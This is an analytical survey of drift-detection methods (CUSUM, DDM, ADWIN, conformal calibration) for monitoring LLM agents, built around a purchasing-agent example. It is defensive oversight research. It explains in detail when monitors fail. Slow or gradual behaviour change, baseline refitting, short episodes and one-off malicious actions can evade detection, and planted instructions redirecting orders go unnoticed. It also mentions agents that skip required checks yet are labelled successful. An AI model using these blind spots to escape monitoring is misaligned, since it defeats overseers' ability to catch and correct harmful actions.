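*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė et al., 2013) describes a stream as pairs $(X,y)$, where $X$ is the input to a model and $y$ is the outcome it should predict. Drift is real if $p(y\mid X)$ changes and virtual if only $p(X)$ changes. In its example, a model picks out relevant property news for someone who wants a home. A new editor with a different writing style causes virtual drift, because the input changes but the same kinds of article stay relevant. If the reader buys a house and starts looking for a holiday home, the drift is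 real, because different articles become relevant even though the input may look the same. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes et al., 2026) notes that a detector can find virtual drift without labels (the true outcomes) but typically needs them to find real drift.

For the purchasing agent, the inputs are its observations, and the outcomes are the results of its actions. If the owner starts asking for paint instead of bolts, the inputs change. If a supplier stops replying to the same quote request it used to answer, the relation between action and outcome changes.

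Real drift can be legitimate and can happen within one episode. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) studies dialogues in which the user revises a request during the conversation, so a response that would have been right early on is wrong later. LLM agents scored 0.469 in these dialogues. When the user gave the final request at the start and only confirmed it for the same number of turns, the agents scored 0.734, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain most of the loss.

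An agent's actions fit this scheme less neatly. An operator usually watches a model's errors to see whether the world has changed, but a behavioural monitor models the agent, with the situation $s$ as input and the agent's action $a$ as outcome. In-context adaptation changes $p(a\mid s)$, so it counts as real drift when the monitor's input excludes the context.

Drift also comes in different shapes:

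| Shape | Observations | Actions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt: one pattern replaces another at once | The supplier directory goes offline | The agent switches from lookups to quote requests | A supplier closes and stops delivering |
| Gradual: two patterns alternate, and the new one becomes more common | More and more suppliers use a new page format | The agent explores less and less often, and otherwise writes to known suppliers | A supplier misses some deliveries, then most of them |
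| Incremental: one pattern changes through many small steps | Prices creep upwards | Each order is slightly larger than the last | Replies take a little longer each time |
| Recurring: an old pattern returns | A seasonal catalogue comes back | The agent explores again after losing its record of who answered | A supplier fails to deliver every weekend |

Gama and colleagues treat a single odd observation as an outlier, not as any of the four shapes of drift. They want a detector to be robust to outliers because a model should not adapt to a one-off event. That is sensible for news articles, but one malicious email from an agent is also a one-off event, so a good drift detector would tend to ignore it.

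### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954 for industrial quality control. It works on a stream of numbers $x_t$, such as 1 when the agent sends a quote request and 0 otherwise.

1. The operator estimates the expected value $\mu_0$ from a stable period.
2. The operator chooses an allowance $K$, which absorbs small departures, and an alarm level $h$.
3. At each step, the detector adds the new value's excess over $\mu_0+K$ to a running sum. If the sum would fall below zero, the detector sets it to zero:

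$$g_t=\max\big(0,\;g_{t-1}+x_t-\mu_0-K\big),\qquad g_0=0.$$

4. The detector raises an alarm when $g_t$ reaches $h$.

This version detects increases, and a mirror-image version detects decreases. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to choose the settings. $K$ is half the smallest shift the operator wants to catch quickly, and $h$ determines the average number of observations before a false alarm on an unchanged process.

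Suppose the purchasing agent's expected share of quote requests is 0.20, the allowance is 0.25 and the alarm level is 3. This allowance suits a jump of 0.50, to 0.70. Each quote request adds 0.55 to the sum, and any other action subtracts 0.45. Before the agent learns, the average change is −0.25 per step, so the sum stays near zero. If the actions were independent, a standard approximation would give about 5,000 actions between false alarms. Then the agent learns which suppliers answer, and the share jumps to 0.75. The sum now rises by $0.75-0.20-0.25=0.30$ per step on average and reaches the alarm level of 3 after about 10 steps.

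The agent has only learned to do its job, but by the usual standards this is excellent detection, because the change was real and the detector raised the alarm quickly.

Monitoring a different stream can improve detection. Suppose the detector counts orders instead, with an expected share of 0.05, an allowance of 0.175 and the same alarm level. The agent that starts spending 40% of its actions on orders raises the sum by 0.175 per step and sets off an alarm after about 17 steps. The useful learner, at 10% orders, lowers the sum by 0.125 per step and rarely sets one off. The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranked these two agents the wrong way round. A CUSUM on orders ranks them correctly because someone decided in advance that orders are what matters. It would also flag an agent that had good reason to place many orders and miss one that placed the usual number of orders for ten times the usual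 quantity.

The Page–Hinkley test is a close relative. It compares the cumulative sum with its own lowest value so far:

$$m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(x_i-\bar x_i-K\big),\qquad \text{alarm if } m_t-\min_{i\le t}m_i>h.$$

Franck and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as CUSUM if the mean is a fixed $\mu_0$, but in concept-drift research $\bar x_i$ is usually the average of all observations so far. The operator then doesn't need to collect a baseline, but the average comes to include the changed behaviour.

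With the same numbers and 50 stable actions before the jump, the average path reaches 3 after 13 steps instead of 10. With only 10 stable actions, it peaks at about 1.2 and then falls, because the running mean approaches the new level too quickly. So an agent that changes early in its episode may never trigger this test, however large the change.

### DDM and ADWIN

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) presents the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which monitors a model's errors and is designed for models that receive feedback on each decision.

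1. After decision $i$, the detector updates the overall error rate $p_i$ and its standard deviation, $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$.
2. It stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point at which $p_i+s_i$ was lowest.
3. It issues a warning when $p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$.
4. It declares drift when $p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$. The operator then trains a new model on the examples that arrived since the warning.

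The rule relies on a normal approximation that needs more than 30 examples. If the error rate rises to the warning level and then falls back, the method treats the warning as a false alarm.

For the purchasing agent, an error could be a quote request that gets no reply. Suppose 20% of the first 50 requests fail. Then $s_{\min}$ is about 0.057, and the drift level is $0.20+3\times0.057=0.37$. If the failure rate jumps to 60%, DDM declares drift after about 20 more requests. If the agent learns and fails less often, $p_{\min}$ falls and DDM raises no alarm.

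DDM raises no alarm over a change that reduces errors, which is an advantage over a detector that monitors actions. But it registers only what the operator counts as an error. In the episode where a planted line sends the agent to a different bolt supplier, the supplier replies and the order goes through, so DDM records a success.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't need a separate baseline. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing*, have the detector keep a window of recent values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When a value arrives, it adds the value to the window and considers the ways of cutting the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$. If the two means differ by more than a threshold, it drops old data and tests again. The threshold they recommend in practice is

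$$\epsilon_{\text{cut}}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\sigma_W^2\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}}+\frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2}{\delta'},\qquad \frac1m=\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1},\qquad \delta'=\frac{\delta}{n_0+n_1}.$$

Here $\sigma_W^2$ is the observed variance in the window, so a stream that barely varies gets a tighter threshold. The second term makes hasty cuts less likely when one part is small. The operator chooses $\delta$, the tolerated probability of a false cut, and the formula divides it by the window length because the detector tests many cuts.

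Bifet and Gavaldà also give a more cautious rule, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2m}\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta'}}$, which assumes the worst possible variance and has a formal guarantee. Gama and colleagues' survey prints this rule with an $m$ twice as large, which lowers the threshold by about 30%, so an engineer should copy it from the original.

ADWIN is slow relative to the length of an agent's episode. Suppose $\delta=0.05$ and the share of quote requests jumps from 0.20 to 0.75. If the observed shares match the expected ones, ADWIN needs 85 more actions to detect the change after a stable period of 50 actions, and 34 after a stable period of 1,000. Shavit's longer sessions averaged 51 calls in total.

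ADWIN also compares only means. If an agent switched from always ordering 200 bolts to alternating between 20 and 380, its mean order would stay at 200 and ADWIN would not detect the change.

### What these detectors assume

CUSUM needs the baseline mean $\mu_0$ before monitoring starts, so quality engineers estimate it in a preliminary phase when the process is running normally. An agent that learns from context may have no such stable phase. Its context is nearly empty at the start of an episode, and each new observation can change its behaviour a lot. The opening actions that Fernandez's monitor stores as its baseline may therefore be the least typical of the episode.

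Averaging over earlier episodes doesn't solve this. If the purchasing agent spends half of each episode exploring and half using what it has learned, its average share of quote requests is 47.5%, which doesn't match its share in either half.

DDM treats errors as independent coin tosses, and ADWIN's guarantee also assumes independent values. Each of an agent's actions depends on earlier ones, because every action enters the context for the next.

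Suppose the agent contacts suppliers in batches, with six quote requests in a row followed by 24 other actions. Quote requests make up 20% of its actions, which matches the baseline, and the pattern never changes. But six requests in a row add 3.3 to the CUSUM, so it crosses the alarm level of 3 in every batch. The operator gets a false alarm every 30 actions instead of one in roughly 5,000.

Published comparisons of detectors may hide this problem. Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificial drifts inserted at known points. They first shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, but this also removed the dependence between neighbouring observations that an agent's log would have.

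**Timely labels.** DDM needs a label soon after each decision showing whether the decision was right. The workshop may not find out whether the bolts fit until they arrive, days after the episode has ended, so DDM would have no labels while the agent is running. Faster signals, such as whether a supplier replied, don't measure whether the decision was right.

When labels are late, engineers often monitor the inputs or the model's predictions instead. This assumes, as Cerqueira and colleagues state, that drift in these quantities indicates a possible loss of performance. But when an agent learns, its behaviour may well change as its performance improves.

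The online textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a standard CUSUM design, with an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm level of five standard deviations. On an unchanged process, it runs for an average of 465 observations before a false alarm. A factory that measures thousands of parts in a long stream can tolerate this many false alarms. If they arrive at a steady rate, about 10% of acceptable 51-action agent episodes would contain one, as would about 35% of acceptable 200-action episodes.

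A higher alarm level would reduce these rates but delay detection, and a single episode may end before the detector raises an alarm. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that one 100-turn dialogue can be too short to reveal a moderate loss of accuracy at a controlled false-alarm rate.

The default settings don't solve this problem either. Cerqueira and colleagues warn that designers often tuned them to the datasets in the original publications. They recommend choosing settings on several datasets and testing them on one that wasn't used to choose them.

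### A test on agents that are still learning

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran drift detectors on two simulated agents in training. A speaker sees the colour of the goal and sends a message to a listener, which then moves towards one of several coloured landmarks. Each episode is one attempt of 25 steps, and training runs for 40,000 episodes. At episode 20,000, the researchers change either the colours of the landmarks or the rule that determines which landmark earns the reward.

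The detectors receive only the total reward from each episode. All use KSWIN, which compares a recent window of values with an earlier one and raises an alarm if their cumulative distributions differ too much at any point. One version applies KSWIN to the raw rewards, and another applies it to their average over the last eight episodes. The proposed method, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), adds a step that measures how quickly this average is changing. The table gives means over three runs, with delays measured in episodes.

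| Detector | Delay after reward change | Delay after colour change | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 251 | 262 | 11 and 8 |
| Averaged rewards | 104 | 52 | 298 and 300 |
| Raw rewards | 18,424 (one run of three) | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0 and 0.3 |

The detector on averaged rewards raised 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 on average, so the delays of 52 and 104 episodes that make it appear fastest are about what alarms unrelated to the change would produce. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) guards against this in its own tests by ranking detectors on speed only if they flag at least 40% of failed runs and leave at least 40% of successful runs unflagged.

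PPR does better than chance. It raised one alarm per 1,900 to 2,400 episodes before the change, then responded within about 260 episodes of it. But three runs per condition is a small sample, and the result depends heavily on the settings. In the colour-change test, averaging over ten episodes instead of eight raised the delay from 262 to 1,100 episodes, and a different weight on recent changes led to no detection. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva took the reported colour-change result from the same three runs they used to compare these settings, a practice Cerqueira and colleagues warn about.

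The alarms before the change are the most relevant evidence for monitoring an adapting agent. The task was constant during those 20,000 episodes, so the alarms came from the agents' own learning and from noise. PPR raised 8 to 11 alarms before the change and another 10 or 11 after it had already detected it. An operator would have seen about 20 other alarms for each one that correctly signalled the change.

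These agents learn by updating their weights, and the detector was meant to detect changes in their task, not their behaviour. A delay of 250 episodes is over 6,000 steps, and few LLM agents would still be on the same task by then. The study shows that a drift detector can work alongside learning when it has thousands of episodes of data, but it does not test detection within an episode with fixed weights.

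### Calibrating on whole episodes

Treating the entire episode as the unit of data avoids several of the broken assumptions. The operator collects episodes in which the agent started with an empty context, learned and succeeded, and sets the threshold so that few of them would have triggered an alarm. Learning then becomes part of the normal pattern. The steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way, as long as the episodes are comparable.

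Robotics researchers use this method to detect failing robots. The simplest version, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, records the highest anomaly score in each successful calibration episode and uses a high quantile of these maxima as the threshold. With 99 episodes and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5% per episode, the threshold is the 95th-smallest maximum. A 5% guarantee of this kind requires at least 19 episodes.

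*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a constant threshold as simple but conservative. If scores normally peak late in an episode, a threshold high enough for the peak is too high for the start, when scores are low. A band that varies over time is tighter, and *Foresight* (2026) gives the steps for constructing one.

1. From $n$ successful episodes, compute the mean score $\mu_t$ and a measure of spread $\sigma_t$ at each step $t$.
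2. For each episode $i$, find its largest standardised excess over the mean, $R_i=\max_t\,(s_t^{(i)}-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$.
3. Take the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these values, $\hat q$.
4. Raise an alarm in a new episode as soon as its score reaches $\mu_t+\hat q\,\sigma_t$.

The method is a form of conformal prediction, which turns past scores into error guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. According to *SAFE* (2025), the probability of raising an alarm at any point during a successful episode is at most $\alpha$. An operator who wants at most 5% of good episodes interrupted can therefore set $\alpha$ to 0.05.

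*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies a related technique to rewards over several episodes. It draws whole past episodes at random, joins them into simulated histories and picks a threshold that few of these histories would cross. It does not assume that steps within an episode are independent or have the same distribution.

For the purchasing agent, a time-varying band would remove the false alarm caused by learning. By step 200, most successful episodes have moved from 75/20/5 to about 15/75/10, so a divergence of 0.286 bits from the opening profile is normal, and the band's upper limit is somewhat higher. But the band allows any behaviour that is no further from the opening profile than successful learning usually is, so the agent that spends 40% of its actions on orders would also pass, with a score of 0.151 bits.

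The operator could store the usual action shares at each step and measure an agent's distance from them. At step 200 the order-heavy agent would then score 0.234 bits and the typical learner close to zero. But an agent that learned much sooner than usual would also stand out.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not the share of dangerous episodes that the monitor detects. Two bolt episodes with identical logs still receive identical scores. The calibration set can also contain bad habits. Mirtaheri and colleagues' adapted agents often succeeded while skipping checks the task required. If an operator labels these episodes successful, skipping checks becomes part of the normal pattern.

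According to *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), the guarantee also requires calibration and test episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that their order could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. Learning agents may not meet this condition, because a new kind of task, a new set of tools or memories carried over from earlier episodes could break it. The paper reports that scores on successful robot runs stayed similar on unseen tasks, which is encouraging. However, these robots follow policies trained beforehand, and learning within an episode gives successful runs another way to differ.

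Success-only calibration also treats unfamiliar behaviour as bad. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) takes a high score to mean that an episode is outside the training distribution, and counts such episodes as failures. In one of its hardware tests, a robot trained only on white and grey towels was given an unfamiliar one. The robot usually failed, so the assumption mostly held, although it was able to succeed. Like the robot when it succeeds, an agent that finds a better method than any in the calibration set is doing something unfamiliar that works, and a monitor of this kind would flag it.

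### What should follow an alarm

Researchers built most of these detectors to help decide when a model needs retraining. Gama and colleagues judged their method, DDM, by the accuracy of the models it produced. On Australian electricity data, a decision tree trained on all past records misclassified 18.7% of the final day's price movements, while one trained only on the records DDM selected misclassified 10.4%. For retraining, it doesn't matter whether the change in the market was good or bad, because the old model is out of date either way.

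Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that detection research focuses on whether a change occurred and leaves open what to do next, with retraining as the unstated default. They point out that a detector based on the error rate can fail to distinguish corrupted input from real drift, and that retraining on corrupted data makes the model worse. Besides retraining, their system can alert a person or restore the previous model.

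In tests on 13 data streams, the new system beat all three main alternatives at once on only four, and only within limited ranges of retraining cost. The researchers had expected it to beat simpler policies throughout, but frequent retraining worked best when the retraining cost was low. However, the new system retrained before a drift had actually started only one eighth to one third as often as a policy that retrained at every alarm.

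Refitting a behavioural baseline to recent actions is the equivalent of retraining. DDM's rule would use the actions since the warning, so the refitted baseline would treat the suspicious behaviour as normal. This is appropriate if the behaviour changed because the agent learned which suppliers answer. But if the agent is following instructions from a web page to send its orders elsewhere, refitting stops the alarms while the orders continue.

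An operator therefore needs to judge the change separately before deciding what to do with the baseline. *DriftGuard* (2026), which looks for stored memories that mislead LLM agents, measures changes in an agent's actions separately from their effects. It compares paired continuations of a run and records action drift if the agent's tool choice, tool arguments or plan structure differs in a way that matters to the task. It measures outcome drift by the effect on security and task completion, because a changed plan does not by itself show that either was affected.

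## How small or slow a change can be detected before an episode ends?

An operator can act on an alarm only if it comes before the episode ends. An episode contains a limited number of actions, which limits the evidence available to the monitor. A small change may therefore go undetected even if the monitor measures the right thing and the operator has set it up well.

### The smallest fall that one window can reveal

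In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Ali Şenol derives a bound for a simple monitor. It records whether each of the last $W$ answers was right, and it raises an alarm if the share of right answers drops below a threshold. The operator can also pool $m$ episodes at the same turn, in which case the share is an average over $mW$ answers. For the monitor to detect a fall of size $\delta$ reliably, the fall must satisfy

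$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0+z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of a false alarm when the monitor checks one full window, and $\beta$ is the detection probability the operator wants. The success rate is $p_0$ before the change and $p_1=p_0-\delta$ after it, so the standard deviation of a single outcome is $\sigma_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ before and $\sigma_1=\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ after. A standard normal variable falls below $z_q$ with probability $q$, so $z_{0.95}=1.645$ and $z_{0.80}=0.842$.

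The numerator has two terms because the threshold has to meet two requirements. It must be far enough below $p_0$ that an unchanged agent rarely falls below it, and far enough above $p_1$ that a changed agent usually falls below it.

For an agent that is right 80% of the time, a monitor with a 20-turn window and a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the observed success rate falls below $0.80-1.645\times0.4/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.65. The agent's true success rate has to fall to about 0.56, a drop of about 0.24, before the monitor detects the change 80% of the time. If the rate fell only to 0.60, the monitor would miss the change nearly a third of the time. Pooling six dialogues lowers the smallest detectable drop to 0.10, and pooling eighteen lowers it to 0.05. Halving the detectable drop takes about four times as much data, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of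 the sample size.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, partly because they rely on a normal approximation, which is rough for 20 yes-or-no outcomes. Raising an alarm at 13 or fewer right answers gives an exact false-alarm rate of 8.7%. Lowering the threshold to 12 cuts that rate to 3.2% but detects the fall to 0.56 only about 72% of the time. The formula also assumes that all 20 answers came after the change, so the monitor doesn't reach the stated detection rate until 20 turns after the change.

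The same reasoning applies to the purchasing agent's actions. If 5% of its actions are normally orders, the monitor can raise an alarm at four or more orders in 20 actions. A threshold of three would cause a false alarm in 7.5% of normal 20-action samples. Orders would have to rise to about 26% of actions for the monitor to detect the change 80% of the time.

### Why repeated looks raise the bound

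The 5% false-alarm risk applies to a single test of one window, but a monitor meant to stop an agent in time has to repeat the test after every turn. From turn 34 to turn 100 it runs the test 67 times, and the risk of a false alarm builds up, as it did over the calls in Shavit's sessions. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied a rolling 5% test of this kind to data used to evaluate language models. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

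The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the 67 looks. This moves the threshold further from normal performance, so only a larger fall crosses it. The formula applies only to a threshold on a window average, so Şenol also simulated the detectors he used in his experiments. The table gives the smallest fall from 80% that each approach detects about 80% of the time. The simulated detectors had 33 turns to respond.

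| Dialogues pooled | Formula, one look | Formula, 67 looks | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Equal division is conservative when windows overlap as much as these do. But if one wrong answer makes the next more likely, the average varies more than the formula assumes, and the bound rises again.

Some methods handle repeated checks more efficiently. *Who Drifted* recommends an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose guaranteed limit on false alarms holds however often the operator checks it. The e-process raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and detected between 83% and 100% of the changes. It still needs enough observations to build up that evidence.

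### A hundred turns of falling accuracy

Şenol tested the detectors on dialogues in which a language model tracks something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, across 100 turns. Each turn reports new events and asks one question, and a program computes the exact answer. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, with 30 dialogues each. He adjusted the difficulty for each model so that none started with accuracy close to 0% or 100%.

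Every dialogue ran in two versions. In one, the model saw the full history, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it saw only the new turn and a correct summary of the current state, supplied by the program. Twelve of each model's 30 dialogues were stationary controls, with questions that were all easy or all hard. In the other 18, the difficulty changed at scheduled turns. Five detectors monitored the dialogues: CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, DDM, ADWIN and EWMA, which tracks an average weighted towards recent values.

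When they saw the full history, all three models answered about 60% of the questions correctly in the first five turns, but only about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy also fell in the dialogues that stayed easy, to 10–14% over turns 21 to 100, so harder questions were not the cause. Models that received the summary scored 82–86% there. The summary shortens the context, removes the model's earlier mistakes and supplies the correct state, so it is unclear from this experiment which of these made the difference. In a separate test on 48 short maths problems, keeping the model's own replies in the context lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69%, so earlier replies can cause some of the decline.

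Accuracy collapsed 20 turns before the main detectors could raise an alarm. They needed 20 turns to fill a window and then ignored the next 20 window values, so the earliest possible alarm was at turn 40. Accuracy also collapsed in the stationary dialogues, which were supposed to define normal behaviour, and in most configurations no threshold on accuracy kept the false-alarm rate within 5%.

Signals that can be computed without knowing the right answer were no better. GPT-4o-mini's stability, the similarity of its replies' text when it answers the same turn several times, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. A monitor that treats erratic replies as a sign of failure would have scored the model as improving. Agreement between the answers those replies gave did fall, from 0.79 to 0.64, but most of the accuracy had been lost long before.

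The detectors had a better chance in the summary arm, where only the scheduled changes remained. Şenol developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. A CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on logical coherence, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, signalled in 11 of 18 changed dialogues and 6 of 12 stationary ones for Llama, and in 16 of 18 and 3 of 12 for Gemma. He later built a CUSUM that could respond sooner, which raised no false alarms in GPT-4o-mini's 12 stationary dialogues but three in Llama's.

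Thresholds have also failed to transfer between models that use tools. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a monitor on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on matched tasks. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy episodes, and its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama episodes raised the AUROC to 0.89. An operator who changes the model should therefore expect to collect new healthy episodes.

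Şenol's models were not the strongest available. Even his hardest questions were too easy for a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, so current models may not lose accuracy this fast on these tasks. The study also concerns lost accuracy rather than dangerous intent, and an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal might show no fall in accuracy.

### Slow changes and the evidence they leave

The window formula assumes a sudden change. For a more general limit, we can ask how much evidence each action provides. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, start from a classical result for sudden changes. If the detector raises a false alarm once every $A$ actions on average, and $A$ is large, the best achievable worst-case average delay is approximately

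$$\frac{\ln A}{D},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old, here with natural logarithms. It measures the average evidence for the change in one action.

Suppose the workshop accepts one false alarm every 5,000 actions, which would affect about 4% of 200-action episodes. If orders jump from 5% to 40% of the agent's actions, $D$ is 0.56 and the delay is about 15 actions. If orders only double to 10%, $D$ is 0.021 and the delay is about 410 actions, about twice the length of the episode. The calculation assumes independent actions and a detector that knows both distributions exactly, so a real detector would usually take longer.

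When a change grows gradually, the early actions contain almost no evidence. Liang and colleagues replace the constant rate with the total evidence $g(n)$ after $n$ actions, and the delay becomes the $n$ at which $g(n)$ reaches $\ln A$. For example, let the size of the agent's orders creep up by a fraction $c$ of its normal standard deviation with each order. If order sizes are normally distributed, the total evidence is about $c^2n^3/6$, which gives

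$$n\approx\left(\frac{6\ln A}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With the same $A$, now counted in orders, a drift of 1% of a standard deviation per order takes about 80 orders to detect, and a drift of 0.1% takes about 370. The slower drift has produced a smaller total change by the time it is detected (0.37 standard deviations instead of 0.8), but many episodes would end long before that.

More data may not help if useful learning is also slow. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, considers a monitor that must keep its false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ for every harmless drift of up to $v$ per step. A fault that moves at $v$ or slower looks exactly like a harmless drift, so the monitor detects it with probability at most $\alpha$, however large it eventually becomes. A fault that pushes the score up at $2v$ can also go undetected if harmless learning pulls the score down at $v$, because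 the score then rises at $v$, which the monitor must tolerate. This is the worst case, and the monitor might detect the fault without the opposing drift. The argument holds for any detection method and any episode length, as did the earlier argument about the two bolt purchases with identical logs.

In Dubey's results on LLM agents, the main monitor detected 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes on four of five datasets, but slow goal drift evaded every monitor that scored how surprising each step was.

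### Robots with drifting sensors

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) measured how fast a gradual change must be for a monitor to detect it. The experiments used four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). For each robot, Hong trained a neural network to predict the next sensor readings, and the monitor used the size of the network's prediction errors. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and after 300 normal steps Hong began adding a disturbance to the robot's velocity readings. The disturbance made the robot's observations drift but did not change its aims, and the robots did not learn during the test.

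Three families of detectors compared prediction errors with those from the first 300 steps. One used a smoothed average of the errors, one used their variance over 50 steps, and one checked whether they exceeded the 95th or 99th percentile of normal errors. Hong also tried CUSUM, but its false-positive rate was above 95% because the prediction errors were not steady even without drift.

In the main test, the disturbance grew linearly, reaching $\varepsilon t$ after $t$ steps. For every detector, the detection rate rose from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of $\varepsilon$. This threshold depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For detectors using the smoothed average, it was between 0.0003 and 0.004 for HalfCheetah and between 0.007 and 0.012 for Hopper. Changing the size of the prediction network hardly affected the threshold. Hopper's network was the most accurate of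 the four, yet Hopper had the highest threshold, so an accurate predictor does not guarantee sensitive detection.

A linear drift keeps growing, so one just below the threshold would presumably become large enough to detect in a longer episode. Hong describes such drift as absorbed into normal variation, but every test stopped 700 steps after the drift began. Atarmla attributes the threshold to monitors that adjust to slow change, but Hong's detectors used a fixed baseline, so this can't be the explanation.

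Hopper, which has one leg, often fell over before any detector raised an alarm. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ it fell 25 steps after the drift began, on average, and no detector raised an alarm. The detectors needed about 50 steps of data. About half of Hopper's episodes ended in a fall even with almost no drift, but drift made falls nearly certain. All the detectors relied on prediction error, so the evidence doesn't show that this failure is "fundamentally unmonitorable", as Hong calls it. A monitor that measured how far the robot was leaning might have given an earlier warning.

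Hong also claims that periodic drift is undetectable. The tests used the disturbance $\varepsilon\sin(2\pi t/100)$, which repeats every 100 steps, and no detector found it at any setting. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative halves of the cycle cancelling out.

However, the two kinds of drift were not matched in size. The linear disturbance grows for up to 700 steps, while the periodic one never exceeds $\varepsilon$. In Hong's example at $\varepsilon=0.01$, linear drift raised the power of HalfCheetah's prediction-error signal to about 200 times its normal level, while periodic drift left it unchanged. But the linear disturbance had reached 7 by the end of that test, and the periodic one never exceeded 0.01. Even the strongest periodic disturbance in the study, 0.5, was much smaller than the linear disturbances that set off many of the alarms.

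The cancellation argument is also doubtful, because the prediction error is a squared distance. Disturbances in either direction can increase it, and squared errors don't cancel.

The size of the disturbance may not explain every result. Some of HalfCheetah's detectors responded to linear drifts that reached only about 0.2 by the end, so they might be expected to detect a periodic disturbance of 0.5. A fair test would give both disturbances the same maximum or average size. Until someone runs that test, Hong's results show only that these detectors missed these particular oscillations, not that periodic drift is undetectable in general.

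### Detection delay and time to harm

As Hopper's falls show, an alarm prevents harm only if the detector catches the change and the agent is stopped before the first irreversible harm.

The CUSUM on orders needed about 17 actions to detect the purchasing agent that spends 40% of its actions on orders. By then the agent has placed about seven orders. This is soon enough if the workshop can cancel orders until the evening, but too late if the first order sends money to a fraudster and the bank can't reverse the payment.

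A detector with a short average delay may still often fail to raise an alarm before the episode ends. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) instead count an alarm as a success only if it comes within a set number of steps after the change. If the alarm must come at the first changed observation, the best rule uses only the current observation. With longer deadlines, the best rule combines evidence from the most recent steps.

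The shorter the deadline, the stronger the evidence each action must provide. With one false alarm per 5,000 actions and a deadline of three actions, each action would have to be roughly 17 times as likely under the fault as under normal behaviour. With a deadline of one action, the monitor can flag only 1 in 5,000 normal actions. Orders make up 5% of normal actions, so flagging every order would raise a false alarm once every 20 actions on average. The monitor could flag an order in time only if it recorded a feature that is very rare in normal orders, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account.

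The available data on LLM agents suggest that there are often only a few steps in which to detect a failure. Dubey applied the monitors to AFTraj-2K, a set of agent runs collected by other researchers, in which 771 runs had failed. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the point where it started to go wrong, and the monitors detected none of these. Only 53 failed runs (6.9%) lasted nine or more steps past that point, and the main monitor detected about half of them. Its AUROC was 0.745, so it ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, but at a nominal 5% false-alarm rate it detected only 4.8% of all failures before the run ended.

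An operator who can't shorten the detection delay may be able to postpone the harm. The workshop could hold each order for an hour before sending it, so that an alarm 17 actions later might still come in time to stop the first order. This works only for actions that can be delayed.

### Why pooling finds common faults but not a single rare one

An operator who runs many episodes can combine the evidence from them. Suppose a new version of the model lowers the success rate in every episode from 80% to 70%. One 20-turn window will usually miss this, but six pooled windows can detect it. Pooling averages out some of the random variation in separate episodes without shrinking the fall they share.

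Şenol pooled his dialogues in groups of six, and a CUSUM then detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. It also raised an alarm in one of the four groups without a change, but four groups are too few to establish the false-alarm rate. Even with no alarms, an operator would need 59 independent unchanged groups to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%.

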